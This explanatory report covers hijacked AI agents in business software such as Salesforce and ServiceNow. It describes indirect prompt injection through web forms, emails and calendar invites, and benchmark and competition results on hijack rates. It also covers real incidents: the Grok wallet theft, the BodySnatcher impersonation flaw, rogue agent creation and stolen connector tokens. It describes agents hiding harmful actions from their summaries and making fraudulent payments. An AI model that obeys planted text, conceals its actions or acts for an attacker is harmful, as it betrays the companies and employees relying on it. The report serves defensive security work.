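# Hijacked AI agents in business software: how permitted actions are chained into attacks, and how to detect it

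## How AI agents work inside business software

An AI agent in business software is a language model that completes tasks by choosing and carrying out actions in that software, such as looking up a customer, changing a field or sending an email. Companies run these agents in Salesforce (sales and customer-service data), ServiceNow (internal requests, such as IT support) and Microsoft 365 (email and documents), often without a person approving each step. The agents read text written by outsiders while holding permissions that those outsiders lack, so an attacker who can exploit this combination can reach the database through an agent instead of breaking into it.

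### Platforms, tenants and records

Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft 365 are software as a service (SaaS), which means a provider runs the software online for many customer organisations. Each organisation has its own area, called a tenant, and the platform prevents tenants from accessing each other's data. This separation protects a company from the provider's other customers, but not from an agent that misuses data within the company's own tenant.

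A tenant's data is stored as records. Each record describes one thing, such as a prospective customer, a support ticket or an invoice, and consists of fields. Some fields accept only a date or a choice from a list. Others accept free text, which is often written by people outside the company. The platform also controls which users may read or change which records, usually through roles, which are named sets of permissions that an administrator assigns to users.

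### How an agent differs from an automation rule

Businesses automated this software long before language models arrived. A typical rule creates a record when someone submits the contact form and assigns it to the salesperson for the visitor's region. A person wrote the condition and the steps, and the same steps run whatever the visitor types in the message box.

An agent's designer gives it a goal, some written guidance and a set of tools, and the model chooses which tools to use and in what order. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) defines an agent as a language-model-based system that perceives its environment, keeps state over several turns, carries out plans through sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

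In Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, tools are called "actions" and are grouped into "topics", each covering one job. According to Salesforce's implementation guide (2025), the agent compares each topic's name and description with the user's request and the recent conversation, and selects the best match. It then uses the topic's instructions and the actions' names and instructions to decide which actions to run and in what order. These instructions are written in ordinary English. In the guide's example, a fictional medical device maker tells its agent to set a new deal's closing date 30 days ahead if the seller doesn't give one.

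Many of an agent's actions are themselves fixed rules underneath. An action that creates a sales record, for example, may call a conventional workflow that gives the same result for the same inputs. But the model still determines whether that workflow runs and with which inputs. A company can therefore test every workflow its agent may use without knowing which ones the agent will combine. Microsoft (2026), which sells monitoring for agents in its Defender security product, likens an agent's capabilities to code running in a sandbox, where natural language steers the code and the sandbox is everything the agent can do.

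Salesforce measures its agents' work in its own units, and reported 3.2 billion "Agentic Work Units" for the quarter that ended in July 2026, up 97% on the quarter before. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) gives the company's figure for the following quarter as 7.2 billion tasks, compared with 4 billion for an earlier period under a restated measure. Because of the restatement, growth can't be calculated by comparing the 7.2 billion and 3.2 billion figures. The newer count also includes AI "features" as well as agents. Use is large and rising fast, but the totals don't show how many of these agents can change records or send messages unattended.

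### One ordinary run

A run is one execution of an agent, from the event that starts it to its last action. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given point in the run. From this context, the model produces a tool call, which is a request for a single action, including its inputs. Other software on the platform checks the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context, so the model never accesses the database directly. The model then produces the next tool call, and so on until the task is done.

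Suppose a hospital buyer fills in a form on a medical supplier's website with a name, an employer, an email address and a message asking for a quote on forty monitors. An ordinary automation rule turns the form into a record, using only the form's permission to create records of that type. No model takes part, so there is no context or tool call. The buyer's message is now stored in the supplier's database alongside records that employees wrote.

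A sales employee opens the record and asks the agent to process it. The platform first checks whether she is allowed to use this agent. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, an administrator can open an agent to users with particular roles, to anyone who has signed in, or to guests who have not. She passes the check, and the context now holds the designer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, her request and the identifier of the record on her screen, but nothing yet from the buyer. The model's first tool call is a request to read the record.

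The platform checks that the identity the agent runs under may read that record, then returns its fields. These include the buyer's message, which enters the context as text alongside the designer's instructions and the employee's request, which are also text. The model reads the hospital's name and makes a second tool call to search for existing customers with that name. Salesforce offers a standard action like this, which takes a name and returns the identifiers of matching records.

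The hospital is an existing customer, so the agent asks for its past orders, its current discount, and a colleague's note about a late payment. The platform checks read permission for these records too. If the checks pass, the agent's context contains both confidential business data and a stranger's message. This is normal, since an agent that could not combine the two would be of little use to the sales team.

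Next the model requests an update that marks the enquiry as qualified and links it to the hospital's account. The platform checks for write permission, which is often narrower than read permission, and adds a confirmation to the context. Finally the model composes a reply to the buyer and calls the tool that saves it as a draft email. The platform checks that the agent's identity may use the email tool. The employee reads the draft, corrects the delivery date and presses send.

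Sending email is an outbound channel, meaning any action or display feature through which data can leave the tenant. The address on this email came from a stranger through the web form, which is normal for a reply to an enquiry. Each permission check tested whether an identity was allowed to perform an action on a record, but none covered the reason for the call or whose words had prompted it.

### Whose authority the agent uses

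Those checks may use the identity of the person who invoked the agent, the person who built it (its maker), or a service account, an account set up for a program instead of a person.

Borrowing the invoker's authority is the most cautious of these arrangements. Salesforce's employee agents run as the logged-in user. ServiceNow calls this running as a "dynamic user" and makes it the default, and a builder can narrow it with a list of approved roles, so that a senior manager who invokes a modest agent doesn't lend it everything she can do. The calculation is a set intersection. Let *R* be the roles of the invoking user, *W* the roles approved for the workflow (a larger process that can call several agents) and *A* the roles approved for the agent. The agent then runs with

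*R* ∩ *W* ∩ *A*.

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes the order in which the platform checks access. The platform first checks whether the user's roles allow access to the workflow, then keeps only the roles in *W*. Next it checks whether the remaining roles allow access to the agent, and keeps only those in *A*. If a tool has its own access list, the platform checks the remaining roles against that too. No stage can add roles. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, applies a similar rule in what it calls delegate mode, where an action must be allowed by both the user's permissions and the agent's skills. In a Microsoft toolkit for developers, too, an agent with permission to read items can't read them for a user who lacks that permission.

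A service account does not follow this pattern. ServiceNow's version is the "AI user", an identity whose roles stay the same whoever invokes the agent. The company recommends it only for specific needs, such as a task that requires higher privileges than the invoker has. ServiceNow notes that with an AI user, execution succeeds even when a user with lower privileges starts it. The fixed roles replace the shrinking set and may well be broader.

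Maker credentials have much the same effect, though perhaps less deliberately. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a maker who adds a tool to an agent can authenticate it with a personal login. Everyone who later uses the agent then reaches the connected service as the maker. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Copilot Studio allows both user and maker credentials by default, and administrators have to turn maker credentials off.

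Limiting every agent to its invoker's authority isn't a complete remedy, because many runs have no invoker. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* describes agents that can start from automatic triggers as well as by hand, and Workday has an "ambient" mode in which an agent works on a schedule under its own permissions. When an administrator blocks maker credentials in Copilot Studio, every tool call needs a live, signed-in user, so agents that start on a schedule or run in the background fail. Unattended agents need standing authority from somewhere, which is awkward because nobody is watching their runs.

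### Connectors and access tokens

Agents usually work across more than one product. A connector is a link that lets an agent use another service, so that a sales agent, for example, can read a shared calendar or post to a chat channel. It usually uses a stored access token, a digital credential that lets software act on an account without the password. The user or the agent's maker signs in once, the other service issues a token, and the connector sends it with each later request. Any program that holds the token can typically use it until it expires or the service revokes it. At that point, Microsoft explains, a Copilot Studio agent that relies on the end user's sign-in asks the user for credentials again.

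Connectors also let outside assistants into the business platform. In December 2026 Salesforce introduced a plugin that gives OpenAI's ChatGPT access to its sales and marketing data, after similar links for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, quotes a Salesforce executive who told reporters that the permissions and controls a company has already set "carry through". The assistant therefore cannot open a record that is closed to the employee, but it can open whatever the employee can, and most employees can open far more than any one task requires.

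### Supervised and autonomous execution

In supervised execution, a person must approve a tool call before it happens, while in autonomous execution the call goes ahead without approval. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* presents supervision as an added layer of security for sensitive or critical actions. Atlassian makes software for tracking work and support requests. Its *Execution modes in Request Resolver* recommends supervised mode partly as a trial for teams that want to see how the agent works before they switch to autonomous mode. It lists deleting files, closing work items and sending external emails as examples of irreversible actions.

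Supervision applies to individual tool calls. In the web-form example, the employee approved only the email, and the agent read the related records and updated the enquiry on its own. Microsoft (2026) takes this approach in a Copilot Studio feature, which it listed on September 1 as in development and due for release that month. Makers can require approval for individual tools, and the person who receives the request can approve the call, approve for the rest of the session, or deny it. The pause does not depend on the agent's instructions, so text that changes the model's plan cannot remove it.

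Microsoft describes a highly autonomous finance agent that runs whenever an email arrives in an invoice mailbox. The agent extracts the payment details, creates or updates a record, and sends the sender a confirmation. Anyone who knows the address can start a run, and no employee sees the run before the confirmation goes out.

### Misleading an agent and controlling one

An attacker can mislead such an agent with text alone. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as the message field of a web form or an email to the invoice mailbox, so that the agent follows them instead of doing its task. The attacker needs no account in the tenant, and the attack doesn't change the agent's configuration or credentials. According to Microsoft, the resulting actions can stay entirely within the agent's permissions. Researchers measure the attack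 success rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim.

A misled agent is an example of a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who plants instructions in a shared document. The agent that processes the document then reads a confidential file that it can open but the employee cannot. Standing authority makes the problem worse. If an agent runs on its maker's credentials, a curious colleague may be able to get such a file just by asking for it, without planting any text.

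Controlling an agent takes more access than planting instructions in text it reads. The attacker must obtain an account that can configure or invoke the agent, or steal a token that one of its connectors uses. The attacker can then rewrite the agent's instructions, add a tool, or skip the model and call the connected service directly. Filtering emails and forms for suspicious text does little to stop this, because the attacker no longer needs to send instructions through them.

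Either route can lead to a hijack, a run in which the agent pursues the attacker's aim instead of the one it was given. Causing harm often requires an action chain, a sequence of tool calls that are each permitted alone but together produce an effect nobody authorised. Chu lists this chaining among the properties that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on plain language models. Chains are hard to detect because legitimate work can involve the same steps. In the ordinary sales run above, the agent read a stranger's message, opened confidential records and prepared an email to an address the stranger had supplied. A detector that flagged this pattern would routinely flag legitimate work. The share of harmless runs that a detector wrongly flags is its false-positive rate.

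## How outside text can redirect an agent, and how often it does

In the sales run, a stranger's text reached the agent through a web form. Business software has many other places where outsiders can write, and an attacker needs only one that an agent later reads. In published tests, the success rate of planted text that an agent reads ranges from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the attack and how the rate is calculated.

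### Where outsiders can write

| Entry point | Who can write there | What brings the text into a run |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | Anyone who visits the company's site | An employee or an automatic trigger asks the agent to process the new record |
| Support ticket | Customers, and often anyone who has the support address | The agent reads the ticket to sort or answer it |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The message starts a run, or the agent searches the mailbox |
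| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send the employee an invitation | The agent summarises the week or prepares for a meeting |
| Shared document | Colleagues, suppliers and others with edit access | The agent opens the document to answer a question |
| Tool response | Whoever controls the web page, record or outside service behind the tool | The platform adds the result of the tool call to the context |

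The last row overlaps with the others because an agent usually reads a ticket or a document by calling a tool. It also covers text that nobody in the company has stored, such as a web page the agent looks up. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack can arrive through the data or the tools a model uses, and that it may need no input from the user.

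A calendar invitation may expose an agent to an attacker's text with little action from the employee. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email security vendor Proofpoint, describes an invitation that appeared in the recipient's calendar before they had accepted it. An agent that summarised the calendar would read the meeting's agenda, including anything an attacker had written there.

Not everyone who plants such text is a criminal. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, mentions job applicants who put instructions in their CVs to sway automated screening. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba's cloud business said it would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had used the prompts to combat abuse.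 A company that trusts text because it comes from a reputable supplier could still have its agents redirected.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database search, for example, treats a customer's name as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains. But a language model's context is a single stream of text, which developers divide with role tags. These tags mark each stretch as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own reasoning, its answer or tool output. The model is supposed to give system instructions priority over the user's messages, and to treat tool output as information rather than commands.

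Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models don't reliably follow these labels because they infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. A model can give a passage the authority of a user's request because it is written like one, even when its label marks it as tool output.

Behaviour alone could not establish this. A model that obeys planted text may have mistaken its source, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that estimate a role from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes for each piece of text). They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained the probes on the results. Since the words stayed the same, the probes could learn only what the tags themselves did to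 the activations. For a piece of text *t* with activation *h*ₜ, a probe gives

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ),

the probability that the model represents *t* as coming from the user.

The researchers then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, though it should have dropped to nearly zero if the labels determined how the models classified text. The probability for tool output never passed 20%. The further a passage was from the start of the text, the less the probes registered it as system instructions, and adding more system tags did not help. This is a problem for business agents, whose designers may write several pages of guidance.

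Higher Userness was linked to more successful hijacks in 1,000 attempts in which an agent had to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same command to send out a file, and only the framing around the command varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role claimed in the framing.

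Ye and colleagues think that when current models resist these attacks, they mostly do so by recognising a familiar kind of attack from training rather than the fact that the text came from a tool. That would explain why models with near-perfect scores on standard tests still fail when people try new wording. It also has a drawback, because a model that flags every request to send a file will flag its own user's requests too.

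The direct measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the probes need access to a model's internals. It is still unknown whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way. Even a model that always correctly identified who wrote a passage would have difficulty in business software, because outsiders' text is full of legitimate requests. The hospital buyer wants a quote for forty monitors, and the supplier wants its agent to help prepare one. The agent has to act on that request and refuse anything in the message that goes beyond the task, so identifying the writer as a stranger is not enough. This seems a good reason to agree with Gavish that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem you "solve" and move on from.

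### How often agents follow planted text

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one large public measurement, from a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models for prizes totalling $40,000. Gray Swan AI, which sells security tools for AI models, designed the test with the UK AI Security Institute and laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The laboratories therefore helped design a test of their own models, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

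The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools for work such as online retail, healthcare and finance, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified a harmless task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action related to the task. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the body of a marketing message. The attacker wins if the agent marks an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, both of which an email agent may well have permission to do.

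In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. This measure is narrower than the attack success rate defined earlier, so it understates how often the agents misbehaved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest reported rate of the 13 models, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. It met the concealment criteria in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in roughly 2% of attempts.

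Across all models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate was 4.82% for agents using tools, 3.13% for those operating a computer and 2.51% for those writing code. The 4.82% figure is the relevant one here, because tool use is the closest of these settings to the agents in Salesforce or ServiceNow. Success also varied widely between scenarios. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final rates, but against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

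An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%. The models had not changed, but the second test excluded the many attempts that had failed.

An attack's success also depends on when in a run the agent reads the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, built 20 scenarios, each solvable in three tool calls, and planted text in one tool's response at a time. With the text in the first response, GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, carried out the attacker's aim in 12 of 20 runs (60%). The rate fell to 20% for the second response and 10% for the third. It was zero for the fourth and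 fifth, but these fell outside the planned three calls, so the zeros are weak evidence about the effect of timing.

Most of this decline came from runs that ended before the agent had made enough calls to reach the text. This happened in 13 of 20 runs when the text was in the second response, and in 13 of 20 when it was in the third. Excluding the runs that Rashidi classed as never reaching the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 runs at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These samples are too small to show whether a model resists better later in a run. The results do suggest that an attack is more likely to succeed when the agent reads the outsider's text early, and an agent that starts work whenever an email arrives reads that text first.

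Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted text in Rashidi's runs, partly because it resisted and partly because it made fewer tool calls. With 20 runs at each position, zero successes is still compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from late 2026, tests newer models on longer work. PromptArmor sells AI risk services and publishes attacks on named products, as in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, so it has a commercial interest in high attack success rates. *FrontierBreach* adds planted text to GDPval, a benchmark of professional office tasks. The text is modelled on attacks that PromptArmor's researchers had found. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' aims include stealing data, deploying ransomware and making unauthorised changes to systems.

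Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models, with rates ranging from 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor has since added a 22nd model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the lowest rate at 2.4%. The following table compares model versions from the same developer and includes PromptArmor's 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
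|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 22.4% (±5.9) | Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3% (±2.9); Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4% (±2.2) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% (±6.7) | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 10.0% (±4.2) | Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0% (±4.2) |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% (±4.0) | Grok 4.7: 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% (±6.8) | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% (±6.5) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% (±6.9) | GLM-5.3: 37.1% (±6.8) |
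| Thinking Machines | Inkling: 39.0% (±6.9) | Inkling 2 Small: 30.0% (±6.5) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% (±6.6) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% (±7.1) |

Meta's two models scored 15.2% and 38.6%, DeepSeek's two scored about 50% each, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 72.9%. Some developers' models have become much more resistant, but Moonshot's newer model did worse than its predecessor, so a company that upgrades its agent's model can't assume the new one is safer. The order of the leading models is uncertain because the margins of error are wide.

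These rates are not directly comparable with the competition's 0.5% to 8.5%, and they are not evidence that agents have become easier to fool. The competition counted every participant's failed attempts, most of them on shorter tasks, and usually required concealment. PromptArmor chose attacks for their strength, and advertises that its benchmark has the highest success rates on leading models from every provider. The rerun of the competition's successful attacks is a closer comparison.

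### Why a low rate may not be safe

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. At 0.5%, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, 100 attempts would still give about 39%. An attacker can easily submit a hundred entries through a web form, and Dziemian and colleagues note that deployed agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

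Real attempts are not independent, however. Some planted texts work on a given agent much of the time, and most hardly ever do. Because 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is a concave function of *p*, resending one text of unknown strength has a lower chance of success than the formula gives for the average rate. If 2% of texts always succeeded and the rest always failed, an attacker who sent one text 100 times would have a 2% chance of success instead of 87%. Milder variation would lower the chance by less.

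The competition's organisers took attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model and tried them again on the same model. At least half succeeded again, whereas fresh attempts on the Claude models had succeeded only about 1% of the time.

Attackers also learn from their attempts. Participants in the competition saw how the agent responded and could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on another. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. On a SaaS platform where many tenants use the same model and similar agents, successful attacks could therefore come in clusters, with long quiet periods before one text works against many tenants.

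Neither the formula nor a test score gives the number of incidents a company should expect. A rough estimate would be

expected incidents = *N* × *r* × *s* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of planted texts that reach the company, *r* the share that an agent reads, *s* the success rate once the agent has read one, and *h* the share of hijacked runs in which the agent's permissions allow real harm. Tests mostly measure *s*, for a chosen set of attacks. *N* is largely unknown for business software, while *r* and *h* depend on how each company has set up its agents.

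Even *s* may differ outside the laboratory. Participants in the competition could see the conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew the exact tool call they needed to produce. A stranger filling in a web form usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns, and such adaptation could raise the rate.

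### What is known of criminal use

Security firms have found a lot of planted text on the public web, most of it crude. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google looked for known patterns, used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and had people review the results. Many early matches were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of the site's own business, or efforts to keep agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to delete files, but most looked like experiments by individual website owners.

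The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count for it, so the rise may have started from a small base. The archive omits most social media and pages behind a login, and contains none of the private emails, tickets and records that business agents read.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security vendor Forcepoint likewise found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but they did find the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tooling. Unit 42 goes further and says criminals are using the technique in attacks. Its main example, first reported in December 2025, is a scam page selling "military glasses", with hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked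 on a deployed ad checker, so the page is evidence only of an attempt.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security vendor Zscaler, describes two live campaigns in mid-2026. One used fake software documentation to persuade coding agents to pay for a $3 licence, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested the licence scam on 26 models in an isolated environment with no real funds. Four of the models made the payment. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier schemes.

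Zscaler did not confirm that any agent had fallen victim. But OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records the campaigns as causing financial losses. Anyone counting incidents from such databases could easily mistake a sandbox test for an actual theft.

Proofpoint also found sellers on closed forums offering tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions, from about $150 a month. The advertisements don't show that anyone has bought the tools or that they work, and Proofpoint doubts that agents would process one of the PDF samples as the seller intended. It had not seen criminals use the email technique regularly or at scale. Its researchers speculate that attackers have had little reason to change methods because deceiving people still works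 well.

A confirmed loss occurred in May 2026, though outside business software. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker used a public reply on the social network X. A digital collectible that the attacker had sent as a gift unlocked the wallet's transfer tools, and Grok's response then authorised the payment. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 4 May and lists one report that puts the loss at $200,000. The attack is arguably closer to a direct prompt than to an indirect one, because the attacker wrote to Grok in public instead of planting text in material it would read for another task.

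The wallet's provider, Bankr, had created it automatically, and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was still under discussion. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the recovery depended on coordination after the transfer, not on limits that could have stopped it.

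Google, Zscaler and Proofpoint describe no comparable loss through an agent in a company's business software. Researchers have shown that such attacks can work on real products, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting a criminal attack because the planted text would be in a private mailbox or database. The employee using the agent might not look for the text either, since the agent's final answer might give them no reason to.

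## Attackers who control an agent or its credentials

An attacker who can message the agent as one of its users, change its configuration or use its stored credentials doesn't need to plant instructions for it to read. The model either obeys what looks like a legitimate user or isn't involved, so the success rates from the injection tests don't apply, and even a model that ignored every planted instruction would offer no protection against these attacks.

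Researchers found the flaws described below in ServiceNow, ChatGPT and Google's agent platform. The theft through Salesloft's Drift chat product and the attack through ConnectWise's backup service were real intrusions. In both, the intruders relied on access that customers had given to an outside application.

### BodySnatcher: giving orders as someone else

A flaw that AppOmni named BodySnatcher let an outsider give orders to ServiceNow agents in an employee's name. AppOmni sells SaaS security, including a product that monitors ServiceNow agents. Its chief of security research, Aaron Costello, found the flaw and demonstrated that an attacker with no login could become an administrator of a tenant. The attacker needed to know nothing about the victim except an email address.

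The problem began with Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which follows fixed workflows for jobs such as resetting a password. Companies connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can use it without opening ServiceNow. When a message arrives from one of these services, ServiceNow must verify that it came from a genuine integration and identify the employee who wrote it. The integration authenticates with a secret, which works like a password. A feature called auto-linking can then match the sender to a ServiceNow account.

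ServiceNow made two mistakes when it added new connections of this kind for AI agents. It used the same secret in every customer's tenant, and it let the connections link a person to an account using only an email address, without multi-factor authentication (a further proof of identity, such as a code from an app). Anyone who had the secret could therefore hold a conversation as any user whose email address they knew.

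AppOmni calls the risk from these mistakes alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could send a message to a human support worker in an administrator's name, which might help with a fraud. But the attacker would not receive the replies, which went to an address the attacker did not control.

The impersonation was serious because of what the agents could do. ServiceNow had built an internal workflow that could start any active agent the user had permission to run, even one never made available in a chat channel. ServiceNow also shipped example agents with its Now Assist AI Agents application, and one of them could create records in any database table, including those for user accounts and role assignments. After having the agent create an account and give it the administrator role, Costello set a password through the ordinary reset page and logged in.

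A rule that limits an agent to its invoker's roles can't stop this, because the attacker picks the invoker. In ServiceNow's formula, *R* ∩ *W* ∩ *A*, *R* becomes the administrator's roles. Only narrow lists of approved roles in *W* and *A* would still restrict the agent.

Supervised execution didn't stop the attack either. The tool that created records needed a person's approval, and the agent asked for confirmation before it created the account and again before it assigned the role. Both times it asked the user in the conversation, who was the attacker. This kind of approval can catch a model's mistakes, but it can't stop an impostor unless the platform separately checks the approver's identity.

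Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the credentials and removing the example agent. Customers on ServiceNow's own servers did not need to take any action. Customers who hosted the software themselves needed at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and at least 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API (the interface that receives the outside messages).

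The flaw became public in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry for it in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, a measure of what an attacker could have done. The entry includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 January, which lists exploitation as "none". TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reported that nobody had seen the flaw in use.

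How far this was an AI flaw is debatable. AppOmni, which sells protection for agents and so has an interest in the claim, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. MITRE's description doesn't mention agents, and covers only an outsider who impersonates a user and does what that user may do. A reused secret and a weak identity check are also old kinds of mistake. But the catalogue files the flaw under "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits AppOmni's argument better than a category about passwords would. The impersonation let an attacker into a chatbot, and the agent's excessive privileges then let the attacker take control of the tenant.

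Costello told TechInformed, a technology news site, that an attacker can do more at a company that has built more agents for powerful or sensitive work. He also said that all customers were at risk because they all received the example agent by default. According to AppOmni's own account, the agent came with the Now Assist application, so he presumably meant all customers who had installed it. That is still a large group, since nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers use Now Assist and Virtual Agent.

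ServiceNow's fix covered its own connections and example agent, but AppOmni warns that customers may have built similar connections or equally powerful agents themselves. It recommends requiring multi-factor authentication when the platform links accounts, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. Requiring employees to log in through the company's single sign-on page would not have been enough, because an agent with such broad powers could have created another way in. AppOmni also advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use, since BodySnatcher could reach idle agents as easily as active ones. ServiceNow flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

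### Creating and altering agents

*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, which companies use to build agents. An attacker who compromised one agent could take over every other agent in the same project, Google's unit for grouping cloud resources.

Even without the flaw, an attacker who stole the account of someone with edit permission would control that person's agent. The flaw extended that control to neighbouring agents. An administrator who lets someone edit a simple question-answering agent presumably doesn't expect to also give them control of the finance team's agent and the records and connectors it can use. A company that reviews permissions one agent at a time would miss this, because each permission looks limited on its own.

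Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, described an attack on the tool organisations use to build agents in ChatGPT. The attack started with a single phishing link and could end with malicious agents in the organisation's workspace.

Attackers have used phishing to get into employees' accounts for decades, and they don't need an agent to read a mailbox once they have access. But an agent they create can keep working when neither they nor the employee is there, and colleagues may take it for another company tool. Resetting the employee's password doesn't delete the agent. Someone has to find it, remove it and disconnect the services it was using, which is difficult if the company has no list of its agents or of who made them.

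### Stolen connector tokens

An attacker with a stolen connector token bypasses the agent, so no model can refuse a request and no approval prompt appears. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help much either, because the user completed it before the service issued the token.

Attackers used this route in August 2025 against customers of Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Its Drift product puts a chat assistant on a company's website and connects it to business systems such as Salesforce. In *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, Foulger (2025) calls this a supply chain attack, meaning that the intruders went through a supplier to reach its customers. Foulger works for Darktrace, a threat detection company that saw unusual activity linked to the attack among its own customers.

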